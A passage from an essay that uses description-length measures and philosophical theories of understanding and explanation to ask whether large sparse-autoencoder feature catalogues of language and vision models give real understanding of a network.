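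The lengths differ only because each feature is sent separately. Both catalogues carry the same information, and a code that used the connection between A and B could send either version in 0.595 bits in the 9 percent case. So the measure favours the catalogue whose entries are closest to independent, which probably helps a reader who has to learn them one at a time. The table leaves out the bits needed to store a third direction, which would make splitting slightly less attractive.

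Arranging features in trees, as they propose, saves very little by the same measure. If 10 percent of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, separate entries for birds and other animals take 0.573 bits per input. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is on, takes 0.569 bits and still requires two catalogue entries.

### The handwriting experiment

In the main experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They chose settings that gave all the autoencoders the same reconstruction error on new images. They then rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits, which hardly changed the error, and compared the message lengths.

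Small catalogues needed many active features, most of which were fragments of pen strokes that could belong to almost any digit. Large catalogues needed few active features, which looked like nearly complete digits, close to copies of particular training images. The large catalogues' messages were long because identifying the active entries took many bits. The shortest messages came from a catalogue of intermediate size, whose features were longer line segments that several digits share.

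This is encouraging, since line segments are roughly what a person would choose as the parts of a digit. But this is a single experiment on images that people already know how to take apart, and Ayonrinde and colleagues haven't shown that the shortest code for a language model's activations gives the clearest features. They again left out the bits needed to describe the catalogue, although MNIST has only 60,000 training images to spread them over. At 8 bits per number, each entry would add about 0.1 bits per image, so a thousand entries would add about 100. Counting those bits would make the best catalogue smaller. The method also requires training a set of autoencoders to choose one, which would be expensive for a model like GPT-4.

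### Three ways to be simple

The lookup table, the catalogue and GPT-2 rank differently depending on the measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to. Conciseness is its description length in bits. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

The active count measures parsimony on a single input, and the catalogue size measures it for the whole account. Both count a simple feature and a complicated one equally. *On the Adaptive Covering Complexity of Strings* (2026), a study of text compression, makes a similar point about its own method, which finds the smallest number of stored phrases that will cover a text. Using the fewest phrases need not give the fewest bits, because phrases differ in how many bits they take to store and to refer to.

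According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, replacing the active count with description length in sparse autoencoders discourages unwanted splitting, gives a reason to prefer one catalogue size over another, and picks out a single best explanation where several were possible. The two-concept example and the MNIST experiment give some support to the first two claims, but only if one accepts leaving the catalogue out of the description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on the right measure of simplicity.

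Kolmogorov complexity is the least useful of the three for a human reader. By this measure, even the weights of Nanda and colleagues' addition network were simple from the start, because the training script and its random seed would reproduce them. But someone who read only the script would not learn that the network uses circles. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program.

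Description length is a better measure for judging understanding, provided it includes the catalogue. But it only roughly indicates how hard an explanation is to follow, since a page of algebra may take the same number of bits as a page of gossip.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organization, has proposed a count that always includes the explanation itself. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures how surprising a network's behavior still is once you have an explanation for it. It then adds the surprise in the explanation, meaning the number of choices or coincidences the explanation had to specify.

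ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on-off inputs. Its two halves feed into one final gate. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Each row of the table adds to the explanation in the row above.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
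| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the gate takes one bit to describe and removes almost 150 bits from the total. The pattern of NOT gates hardly reduces the total by itself, but together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. For every input, one half outputs TRUE, so there is nothing left to explain.

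The shortest theory of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE". It is correct but doesn't explain why this circuit produces those outputs, just as the rule for addition modulo 113 contains nothing about circles. Surprise accounting requires the explanation to be about the given circuit. It also doesn't spread the explanation's bits over a growing supply of data, because what is being explained is fixed from the start.

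ARC applies the same reasoning to a network that has memorized facts. If the network generalizes in some way, an explanation that uses that generalization may have a lower total than a lookup table. If no explanation has a lower total, "then the lookup table explanation is good enough." On this view, a long catalogue could be the best possible explanation of a large model, so its length would not be a valid objection to it.

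But ARC wants explanations that software can use to check how a network will behave, so no person has to read them. A table good enough for that purpose may still be far too long for anyone to understand. ARC's standard is therefore compatible with the first step of the argument, but it gives a reason to care less about the conclusion.

It is also far from being tested on a large model. ARC suggests automatically adjusting an explanation's parameters to minimize the total surprise, perhaps with something resembling a sparse autoencoder. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, the team has since turned to the theory of simpler networks with random weights. The team is investigating whether an algorithm that uses such a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling.

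### Blocks of directions

The most extensive comparison in bits so far concerns a different kind of catalogue. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together, because some concepts seem to occupy curved shapes that one direction can't capture. A block might represent curves in an image, for instance, with its internal coordinates giving their orientation. They tested the idea on DINOv3, a vision model, and compared blocks with ordinary sparse autoencoders by this formula:

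$$L(x)=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(z)+L(r)+\frac{L(D)}{N}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which *k* of the *G* blocks are active. *L*(*z*) is the number of bits needed for the coordinates inside those blocks, and *L*(*r*) is the number needed for whatever the blocks fail to reconstruct. *L*(*D*) is the length of the catalogue in bits, divided over *N* tokens (here *D* stands for the stored directions, not their number). This count is more complete than the one Ayonrinde and colleagues used, since it includes both the error and the catalogue.

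Most of the saving comes from the first term. If there are 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks are active, identifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits. An ordinary catalogue of the same 24,576 directions, with 48 active, would need about 497 bits because the sender has to identify each active direction separately.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 versions, covering three designs and blocks of up to 32 directions. They allowed an error of 20 percent of the variance because DINOv3's features could lose that much without getting noticeably worse at classifying images or dividing them into regions. For their main design, blocks gave a shorter description than single directions at every catalogue size and active count they tried, and the best block size was between two and four. For a design with fewer constraints on the directions, the best size was between one and three,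 so single directions sometimes did as well as blocks. Description lengths differ little near the minimum, and Fel and colleagues consider the direction of the effect reliable but not the exact block size.

In their plain-language account, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the result as a more efficient explanation of the model, but add that blocks are unlikely to be the right assumption everywhere. The bit counts are for a vision model, so they don't show how many bits blocks would save in a language model.

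They also do not show that the whole account is shorter. The main comparison keeps the number of entries the same but gives each entry several directions instead of one, so a catalogue with three-direction blocks stores about three times as many numbers as the ordinary catalogue it outperforms. If the total number of directions stays the same instead, the number of entries falls by two thirds, but the catalogue takes almost exactly as many bits to store. For 8,192 three-direction blocks and a hundred million tokens, the catalogue takes about 250 million bits under the formula, which adds only 2.5 bits per token.

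## Understanding as compression, and as being able to find the answer

The argument against catalogues started from the premise that understanding a network as a whole requires an account short enough for a person to grasp and use. Wilkenfeld gives a reason to believe this in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), where he argues that to understand something is to have a compact representation of it and be able to generate the information you need from that representation. Other philosophers treat understanding as an ability and judge people by the questions they can answer, no matter how much material they consult. If they are right, a researcher with a good search tool might understand a network through a list of 12 million labels.

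### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld's logic students, just after cramming for an exam, may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorized. But he can work it out from a few basic facts, rules and rules of thumb, and he thinks understanding consists in being able to do this. By his definition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description length.

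The object can be anything, including a person, a painting or a theory, so a neural network qualifies. The context determines how much is enough and which information is useful. Passing a logic course takes less than running a logic department, and the fonts used in a logic book are technically information about logic but don't help in a logic exam. Wilkenfeld adds that the person needs some idea of what is relevant. Otherwise, someone who produced every fact indiscriminately would count as understanding better than someone who produced only the relevant ones.

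What a person can generate depends on what she has stored and on the mental process that unpacks it. The result mustn't contain too many falsehoods. Otherwise a contradiction would be the best account of everything, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Wilkenfeld measures length with the minimum description length principle, which adds the length of the theory to the length of the data when described using that theory. Researchers have applied the same measure to feature catalogues.

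The definition ranks people but sets no limit on how long an account can be. Wilkenfeld gets a limit separately, by considering the smallest mental state that would be enough to understand some very complicated thing. If that state is too complicated to fit in a person's mind, it can't be what we credit her with when we say she understands. If it does fit, it is simpler than the thing itself. So people who understand very complicated things do so by way of something simpler. This conclusion is close to the first step of the argument, but it assumes that all of the understanding is in the person's mind.

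### The memorized proof and the late father

When Wilkenfeld was in graduate school, a fellow student memorized an entire soundness proof (a proof that a logical system never leads from truths to a falsehood) so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers the general plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and fills in the rest. She would also be stuck if she forgot the rules or how to do a proof by induction, but she can work out far more from what she remembers.

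Someone who had memorized all 12 million live labels in the largest Claude catalogue would be in the student's position in one respect, because if she forgot a label, the others wouldn't help her recover it. For example, the catalogue has features for about 60 percent of the London boroughs, and knowing that one borough has a feature wouldn't tell her whether another does.

She is better off than someone who has memorized a proof in two other respects. First, the other labels remain just as useful if one is missing, whereas a missing step breaks the proof. Second, each label describes many cases, whereas a memorized proof gives only that one proof. A feature that is active once in 12 million tokens is active about 80 times in a billion, and one label covers all of those occasions. So the catalogue does compress something, but nothing in it generates the entries the way the rule for addition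 generates the lines of an addition table.

Wilkenfeld's other example is his six-year-old daughter, who asks why he is late from work and learns that a meeting ran long. A colleague had objected that the girl now understands why he is late, although she has only one fact and nothing to unpack from it. Wilkenfeld agrees that she has some understanding. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can also work out why this one might have run long and how he probably felt during it, so she understands his lateness better, which is all the definition requires.

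By the same standard, a person with the catalogue can have some understanding of a single output, such as Claude's description of itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone told that researchers had forced the bridge feature far above its normal range knows why Claude said this, just as the daughter knows why her father was late. To be in the spouse's position, they would also need to predict what Claude would do at half that strength, or if asked for computer code.

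Some philosophers would deny even this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Bradford Skow's example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid. Skow thinks this person doesn't understand why the paper turned red unless they also know how acid does this. The usual reply is that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few could describe the mechanism. A third view is that people in these cases do understand, but only a little, which seems right for the daughter and the reader of labels.

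The bridge example is also unusually easy, because the researchers had produced the output themselves and so knew its cause. On an ordinary prompt, the reader gets up to 300 labels for what was present but no indication of which ones mattered.

### A ZIP file of the weights

ZIP, the ordinary file-compression program, probably compresses a network's weights better than any existing interpretability method does, yet nobody would say that the zipped file helped them understand the network. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* takes this objection to the idea that understanding is compression from a question by Jake Mendel.

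One commenter on the post guesses that most of the saving comes from the wasteful way computers store numbers. Trained weights are distributed roughly like random draws from a bell curve. A standard 32-bit number uses 8 bits for its order of magnitude, but a good code for such draws would need only about 2.5. If the guess is right, even an ideal compressor would shrink the file by only about a sixth, and it would shrink a file of random draws from the same curve by just as much. The commenter suggests compressing both and comparing the results.

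Another reply gives an example of structure that ZIP misses. Suppose a network contains a two-by-two grid of weights with 0.588 and −0.809 in the top row and 0.809 and 0.588 in the bottom row. ZIP can exploit the repeated digits, but someone who knows geometry will see that the grid rotates points by 54 degrees and can replace all four numbers with that angle. (The reply says 36 degrees, which would be correct if the two values were swapped.) This description is shorter and also shows what the weights do.

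Wilkenfeld considers a similar objection. A person might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a quick rule for that run, and memorize the rest by brute force. She would have less to store but wouldn't understand the proof any better. He replies that his account is about compression a person could actually use, and that hardly anyone could store a proof that way. The same reply works against the ZIP file, since nobody can unpack millions of weights and run the network in their head. But it no longer works if the person can use a computer, because she can then generate every one of the network's outputs from a comparatively short compressed file.

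### Short files and quick answers

The post proposes a different fix, requiring that a compressed account also be locally decodable, meaning that you can answer a question about any one part of the network by reading a small part of the account. An ordinary ZIP file fails this test because its later parts refer back to earlier ones, so you have to unpack it from the beginning.

Locally decodable codes, an established subject in computer science, let you recover any bit of a message by reading only a few bits of the code. If you read just two, the length of the code has to grow exponentially with the length of the message. According to the post, this hints that understanding needs both shortness and quick access, and that there may be a fundamental limit on having both.

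However, a locally decodable code is large partly because it must still give the right answer when some of it has been corrupted. The simplest scheme that recovers a bit by reading two bits of the code, the Hadamard code, stores one bit for every selection of bits from the message, recording whether that selection contains an odd number of ones. A message of 20 bits becomes a code of 1,048,576. To recover the seventh bit, you pick a selection at random and read its stored bit, along with the one for the same selection with the seventh bit added or removed. The two differ exactly when the seventh bit is a one. More than half a million pairs would work equally well, so even if 5 percent of the code is wrong, at least 90 percent of the pairs still give the right answer.

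All that length protects against damage. If nothing can be damaged, you can store the 20 bits as they are and find any of them by looking in one place. Compressed storage can also be quick to read. Someone replying to the post recalls that ZIP's method is fairly easy to adapt for this. One way is to cut the file into blocks of a thousand weights, compress each block separately, and keep an index of where the blocks begin. You then unpack only one block to read a weight, and the index adds about 0.1 percent to the file. The rule for addition modulo 113 does far better, since it replaces 12,769 answers with one line and gives any of them directly.

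Understanding might also require being able to recover from damage, since the student's trouble was that he couldn't replace a lost step. The logician can work out the lost step without a spare copy because the steps of a proof depend on one another. A locally decodable code can't rely on such connections because it has to protect every possible message, including those with no pattern. We can therefore learn little from the redundancy it needs about what a person needs to understand something orderly.

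The ZIP file in blocks is also a problem for the proposed repair. It is compressed, and any weight in it is quick to find, but it explains the network no better than the original ZIP file. One reply is that an explanation may have quite different parts from the file, so it is unclear why locality should concern the file's parts at all. Another is that AI safety requires retrieving the network's behaviour, and a compact account can leave most of that work undone. For example, someone who had only the training data, the architecture and the training algorithm would still need to do a lot of work to learn how the network behaves. So the requirement should be that a small part of the account is enough to answer a question about what the network does.

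The catalogue partly meets this requirement, since you need at most a few hundred of its 12 million entries to find out what Claude represented on a token. The ZIP file is shorter than the original weights but useless for such questions. The catalogue is very long, but a description can be both short and easy to look things up in, so the need for lookup doesn't fully explain the catalogue's length.

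Quick access to single entries may also be the wrong kind of access. Morales Carbonell's *Compressing Graphs* discusses a thought experiment by Georgi Gardiner about two robots, Alpha and Beta, that have the same information on a topic. Alpha stores it as a list of statements, while Beta stores it with explicit connections, something like hyperlinks. Gardiner argues that Beta is better off because no number of further statements could replace the connections. Morales Carbonell builds on this, proposing that a person who understands something has a web of linked items that she can compress. A catalogue of labels stores its information as a list, as Alpha does.

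### Answering what-if questions

Some philosophers regard understanding as an ability to use information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henk de Regt and several others hold that people who understand something can apply it to new cases and draw new inferences from it. A car mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen. Alison Hills describes the ability as "cognitive control". Someone might accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how that reason supports the conclusion. Hills thinks that to understand why giving is right, they must be able to use that connection in inferences of their own.

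Kuorikoski and Ylikoski give the most definite version in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015). They say that understanding is the ability to make correct inferences about what would have happened if things had been different, or what would happen if someone changed them. The more of these what-if inferences a person gets right, and the more precisely, the more she understands. They test understanding by asking questions and checking the answers, since they don't regard it as a special state of mind. A feeling of having understood isn't evidence of understanding, because people regularly overestimate how well they understand things.

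This test doesn't limit the length of what the person answers from, so it is the most promising way to reject the first step of the argument. Wilkenfeld thinks the lack of a limit is a mistake. He once held a related view, that understanding a proof partly means being able to correct small errors in it. He now objects that a person could have this ability but still be working by rote, because she could have memorized a procedure for correcting errors that is more complicated than the proof itself.

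Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could reply that rote learning fails as soon as someone asks an unexpected question. That reply is convincing for proofs but less so when the possible questions are limited. The table of 12,769 sums contains the answer to every what-if question about the addition network's inputs. It lacks answers only to questions about the inside of the network, such as what would happen if you removed one of the five frequencies. So on an ability account, whether someone with a long list understands depends heavily on which questions you ask them.

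Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would measure how much understanding a tool adds by comparing the correct what-if inferences people can make with and without it. For the catalogue, the fair comparison is with someone who already has the network and can run it. She can change a passage about San Francisco to be about Chicago and see what Claude writes. She can also alter the activations, but without a catalogue she wouldn't know which of the countless possible changes relates to the Golden Gate Bridge. With a catalogue, she can strengthen or remove that concept and see what happens.

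However, you can make the change and see what happens without understanding anything. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's own example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of a city, a checkerboard with two kinds of residents who move if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. The board ends up highly segregated even if everyone is content to be in the minority, as long as at least about a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. Researchers use the board to draw conclusions about cities because they can't rearrange a city to see what happens, whereas anyone who has a network can rearrange it at will. The catalogue therefore contributes to understanding mainly when it lets someone predict the result of a change before running the network.

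Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also require the predictions to be right, as does Wilkenfeld, whose definition calls for an accurate representation. GPT-4 predicts text much worse when it runs on its catalogue's reconstruction of its activations, so someone who reasons from that catalogue is reasoning partly about a weaker model.

### A person with a search tool

No one will memorize 12 million labels, so in practice the person who might understand is a researcher with a search tool. Toon's *Where is the understanding?* (2015) gives the best argument for counting the tool as part of that understanding. He imagines an aeronautical engineer, Barbara, whose friend Tom asks her about Dutch roll, a complicated swaying motion of aircraft in turbulence. Barbara remembers the principles but can't connect them in her head. With pen and paper, she writes down simplified equations, sketches the plane from one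 moment to the next, and works out how the motion arises. She can also work out what would happen with swept-back wings.

Toon thinks nobody would hesitate to say that Barbara understands Dutch roll, even though she does part of her reasoning on paper. If understanding had to be unaided, scientists would understand much less of the world than we suppose. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski go further and attribute the understanding to the scientist and the model as a pair. Wilkenfeld's argument for a limit on length doesn't apply to such a pair, because an account too complicated for a mind alone may still fit in a mind and a computer together.

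Toon also sees that this needs a limit. Suppose Tom is at his computer with the web address of a university course on aircraft stability. He has access to everything he needs and might work through it given enough time, but he doesn't understand Dutch roll. To exclude him, Toon borrows conditions that Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed for when a notebook can count as part of someone's memory. The person must normally use the source, have it reliably available, be able to get the information easily, and accept it automatically. Toon adds that we are less inclined to credit people with understanding if they answer slowly or hesitantly.

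A researcher with a fast search tool meets the conditions on access, but she shouldn't meet the condition on trust. Labels can be too broad, like the label "stop" that Gao and colleagues discuss, and many features are hard to label at all. If she accepts every label automatically, without checking it against examples, she will sometimes believe that she understands a feature when she doesn't.

The catalogue's user also differs from Barbara in that she is looking up things she doesn't know. Barbara already knows the principles behind everything on her paper, and the paper helps her combine them. Toon considers a version of Barbara who needs a prompt card to recall the equations, and he is inclined to say that she would still understand in some cases. A researcher who has studied a few hundred related features for months, and uses the tool to remind herself of the details, might be in that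 position for those features, but she is much closer to Tom for the other 12 million.

Wilkenfeld judges understanding by whose work produces the answer. An astronomer whose computer has frozen still understands supernovae, because she knows roughly what the result should look like, knows how to get a precise one, and remembers earlier results. Someone who knows only which button starts the program, or only whom to ask, understands very little. If the catalogue's user lost her search tool, she would keep the general patterns she had noticed and the labels she remembered, which seems a reasonable measure of what she understood herself.

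The pair might still understand more than she does. Toon mentions philosophers who accept that thinking depends heavily on tools but deny that the tools are part of the thinking, and he doesn't claim to settle that dispute. Even if Toon, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are right, the pair has to make correct what-if inferences, and a search tool that finds labels leaves most of the inferring to the person.

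### A group

People also say that groups understand things. Toon's example is that scientists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, now understand why fundamental particles have mass. He doesn't pursue the point, but Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that scientific understanding proper is collective. It is what a scientific community can work out and do together, and what goes on in any one scientist's mind matters only indirectly.

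The catalogue's length would be much less of a problem for a group. A thousand people could divide the 12 million labels among themselves and read 12,000 each, which would take about five working weeks at a minute per label. Each person could specialize in a subject, such as medicine or computer code, and refer other questions to colleagues. No one would know the whole list, just as no physicist has mastered every part of a large experiment.

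One objection to saying that the group understands the network is that its members may not be able to pass their understanding to one another. If the labels were assigned at random, those for the 300 features on a single token would be spread across about 260 people. Sorting the labels by subject would reduce that number, but the specialists would still have to combine what they know, and understanding may be harder to pass on than facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Linda Zagzebski's argument that each person has to see the connections for herself, and Hills's argument that an ability can't be passed on by telling. Others reply that a single word can be enough if the listener has the right background. Someone who asks why you are late and hears "traffic" understands because they already know that traffic causes delays.

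The physicists have that kind of background. They share a theory short enough for each of them to learn, and because of it they can make sense of new results from other parts of the experiment. Wilkenfeld remarks in a note that institutions may also be able to understand, but that their understanding may derive from that of their members. That fits the physicists well, many of whom could individually explain where mass comes from. The thousand label readers share no theory of the network. Between them they could name nearly everything the catalogue finds on a token, but they could not learn from any of their lists how those features led to the next word.

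## Understanding as unification, and catalogues in other sciences

The physicists have a theory from which many separate results follow, and the label readers lack one. According to the unificationist account of explanation, science gives us understanding by finding such theories.

### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, says that physics mostly explains regularities, such as the fact that water turns to steam when heated, and only rarely explains single events. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists already knew how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related, that lighter gases diffuse faster, and how much heat it takes to warm each gas. All three follow from the laws of mechanics, and so do the orbits of the planets and the way bodies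 fall near the earth, so physicists can accept one basic fact instead of five. If the theory explained only how pressure, volume and temperature are related, Friedman thinks, physicists would merely have exchanged one unexplained fact for another.

A basic fact can itself be strange and unexplained, because what matters is how many facts we must accept without explanation in total. Friedman therefore calls scientific understanding "global rather than local". If he is right, a catalogue that explains a network's response to one prompt does not yet provide understanding of the network.

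The difficulty is in counting facts. Anyone could join the five old laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman's answer is to count two statements separately if there are sufficient grounds for accepting one that aren't also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. Suppose *C* is the set of a law *S*'s consequences that scientists could accept independently of *S*, and *n* is the smallest number of independently acceptable statements, none of which can be split further, that are equivalent to a set. Then *S* explains the laws in *C* if

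$$n(C\cup\{S\})<n(C)$$

The laws of mechanics reduce *n* from five to one, or at least to a smaller number, but joining the five old laws with "and" leaves it at five, because each still rests on its own evidence.

Friedman was writing about physics, so applying his count to a feature catalogue is an extrapolation. Each entry describes a regularity, such as a direction being active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The evidence for the label is the set of passages on which that direction was active, and those passages are usually not evidence about the next entry. The largest Claude catalogue therefore contains about 12 million separate facts, or perhaps rather fewer if the evidence for a broad feature also counts towards the narrower ones it splits into. Collecting these facts in one file doesn't unify them, so in Friedman's terms they are like the gas laws before the kinetic theory.

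Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's chance of having its own feature depends on how often the concept appears in the training text. This one statement covers many entries in the catalogue, so it is a real unification, but a small one. It concerns which features the method finds and doesn't help explain what Claude does with them.

### Few patterns, many conclusions

In 1976 the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that Friedman's definition excludes explanations that scientists use all the time. By that definition, a law that can be split into independently acceptable parts can't explain anything, because the parts are already among its consequences and are together equivalent to it, so adding the law doesn't change the count. But many explanations need two separate laws. For example, the gas law and the conservation of energy together explain how a gas's pressure falls when it expands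 without gaining or losing heat, and neither is enough alone.

William Roche and Elliott Sober, in *Explanation = Unification?* (2017), think changing one element of the definition would meet this objection. They also argue that independent acceptability has serious problems. Friedman admits he has nothing very illuminating to say about it. The figure of 12 million facts depends on that idea, so it is only a rough guide.

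Kitcher's alternative is to count patterns of argument instead of facts. He proposed this in 1981, and Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), works it out in detail. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a record of which sentences are premises and how the others follow. The simplest one he takes from genetics goes roughly like this:

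1. A gene has two forms, *A* and *a*, and *A* is dominant.
2. Individuals with *AA* or *Aa* have trait *P*, and those with *aa* have trait *P′*.
3. The parents have such-and-such pairs.
4. A parent passes on each of its two forms with probability one half.
5. So the expected pairs among the offspring are such-and-such.
6. So the expected traits among the offspring are such-and-such.

If both parents are *Aa*, three quarters of the offspring should have trait *P*. The same steps work for flower colour in peas and wing shape in fruit flies. For Kitcher, knowing a theory means having absorbed its patterns, which is why a student can recite a textbook's equations and still be unable to do its exercises.

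On Kitcher's account, a set of patterns unifies better if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has stricter ones. He leaves open how to weigh these three criteria. He needs strictness because a single pattern loose enough to fit any argument would otherwise rank highest. But a pattern so strict that only one argument fits it unifies nothing.

### One pattern or twelve million

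Kitcher doesn't discuss neural networks, so applying his test to a catalogue takes some interpretation. If the argument is "these features are active at these strengths, so the activation is roughly the sum of their directions", then a single pattern covers every token the network processes.

How strict it is depends on the active count. Once a catalogue has slightly more directions than the activations have dimensions, and the directions are well spread out, some sum of them will reproduce any activation at all. The pattern excludes something only if few features may be active at a time. Take the GPT-2 catalogue of 25,000 features, about 65 of them active on each token, which captures 93 percent of the variance. It takes about 1,100 bits to specify the active features and their strengths. By a standard result in information theory, reproducing 768 numbers of pure noise that accurately would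 take an average of at least

$$\tfrac{768}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.07}\approx 1{,}470\ \text{bits}$$

This catalogue couldn't have fitted just anything, so its success does reflect some order in GPT-2's activations. But beating pure noise is a weak test, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and that alone makes them easier to reproduce. The pattern also becomes less restrictive as the catalogue grows, because there are more sums to choose from. In the infinite catalogue that Gao and colleagues describe, a single feature can fit any point, so the fit would show nothing about the network.

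A more serious problem is that the argument uses the strengths of the features as premises, and the encoder computes those strengths from the same activation the argument is supposed to explain.

Arguments of this kind cause trouble for Kitcher's theory in general. Gijsbers (2011) explains in *Explanation and determination* that you can replace any pattern with one that has the same conclusions but derives each of them from itself. The number of patterns stays the same and the new one is at least as strict, so by Kitcher's criteria everything would explain itself. Kitcher noticed this in 1981 and excluded any pattern that could yield every sentence if you relaxed its filling instructions. Gijsbers answers with the pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon". However you fill in α, the conclusion is that something is bigger than the moon, so the pattern passes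 Kitcher's test but explains nothing.

The catalogue's pattern passes for the same reason, since all its conclusions are about activations. It is less empty than the moon pattern, because 65 features and their strengths take fewer bits to write down than 768 numbers. But it only shortens the description of an activation and doesn't explain why the network produced it.

An explanation can avoid the circle by starting from the text and using the labels. For example, the passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and feature 31,164,353 is active on such passages, so that feature is active here. If the subject and the feature number are blanks, this is a single pattern with 12 million ways to fill it. The fixed words exclude almost nothing, so the pattern is strict only because of the list of permitted pairs, which is the catalogue itself. If the subject and number are fixed, there are 12 million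 patterns, all very strict. Each gives more than one conclusion, since even a rare feature recurs. That is better than Kitcher's extreme case of a pattern that fits only one argument, but not much better for a list this long. Either way, someone has to supply all 12 million pairings, and none can be worked out from the others.

Genetics also needs a long list of fillings, because someone has to find out which genes affect which traits, but you can derive more from them than from a feature's label, which lets you derive only when that feature is active. If ten genes are inherited independently and both parents have one dominant and one recessive form of each, ten fillings are enough for a refined version of the pattern to give the expected proportion of offspring with each of 1,024 combinations of traits, without anyone having to list them. The proportions range from 5.6 percent for all ten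 dominant traits to just under one in a million for none. In the addition network, one formula and five frequencies give even more, 1.44 million scores.

The closest published argument is about a network's weights. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), considers a medical system that grades the density of breast tissue from images. He was replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued that complexity doesn't make a network less explainable under four other theories of explanation. Prasetya agrees about those four but thinks Kitcher's theory gives a different answer. He treats each run of the system as an argument, with the pixels and weights as premises and the grade as the conclusion. The argument pattern is strict, since only pixel values can fill its blanks. But its conclusions cover only breast tissue, and it has a huge number of premises because every weight is one.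 Prasetya concludes that neither this system nor AI systems in general provide unifying explanations.

Prasetya's point about the narrow range of conclusions wouldn't apply to a language model. His point about premises is weaker, because Kitcher counts patterns, and the system puts every image through the same calculation. The weights could count as one long pattern or as millions of premises, and the same question arises for the catalogue. Prasetya also allows an exception for networks whose weights follow from a smaller set of principles. The addition network arguably qualifies, because its weights follow from a short training script, though the script doesn't explain how the network adds.

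### Unifying without explaining

So a derivation can start from very few premises and still leave out what we wanted to know. Gijsbers argues more generally that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation.

One of Gijsbers's arguments that unification isn't sufficient for explanation concerns the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the length of the shadow doesn't explain the height, although you can calculate either from the other. Kitcher says that we explain the sizes of things by how they originated and what has happened to them since. This pattern works for every object, whereas one based on shadows would unify less because many objects cast none. Gijsbers replies with a pattern that starts from an object's final state and works backwards. The known basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions, so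 this pattern yields as many conclusions as Kitcher's, yet we don't think that later states explain earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes the same point about the planets. It adds that one could accept this result and deny that fundamental physics has a preferred direction of explanation, but that Kitcher doesn't do so.

Labels also support inferences in both directions. You can infer from a passage about the bridge that the feature is active, or infer from the active feature that the passage is about the bridge. Only the first inference follows the order of the network's computation, but the catalogue's unifying power gives no reason to prefer it.

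Gijsbers's other argument uses the example of a town destroyed by a tornado. Only a list of the residents survives, recording their clubs and whether they were bald, and it shows that every member of the Rotary was bald. With enough members, the pattern "X belonged to the Rotary, all its members were bald, so X was bald" gives so many conclusions that adding it makes our knowledge of the town more unified, even though joining the Rotary didn't make anyone bald.

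A feature's label could be a coincidence of the same kind, and we couldn't tell by counting the passages it fits. Researchers have better evidence for the Golden Gate feature's label, because when they artificially increased the feature's activation, Claude's behaviour changed to match. They have tested very few of the 12 million features this way.

To show that explanation doesn't require unification, Gijsbers criticizes Gerhard Schurz, who developed a later version of the theory with Karel Lambert. That version measures how many facts remain underived, so deriving a fact from itself gains nothing. Schurz requires the premises of an explanation to be less in need of explanation than the thing they explain. In his example, you see your colleague Peter fall past your third-floor office window, then learn that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet. Schurz thinks this satisfies us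 because such tests aren't puzzling. Gijsbers objects that if the test makes Peter's fall likely, the fall can't be much more surprising than the test. He argues that the test still explains the fall, and that some explanations leave our knowledge less unified than before.

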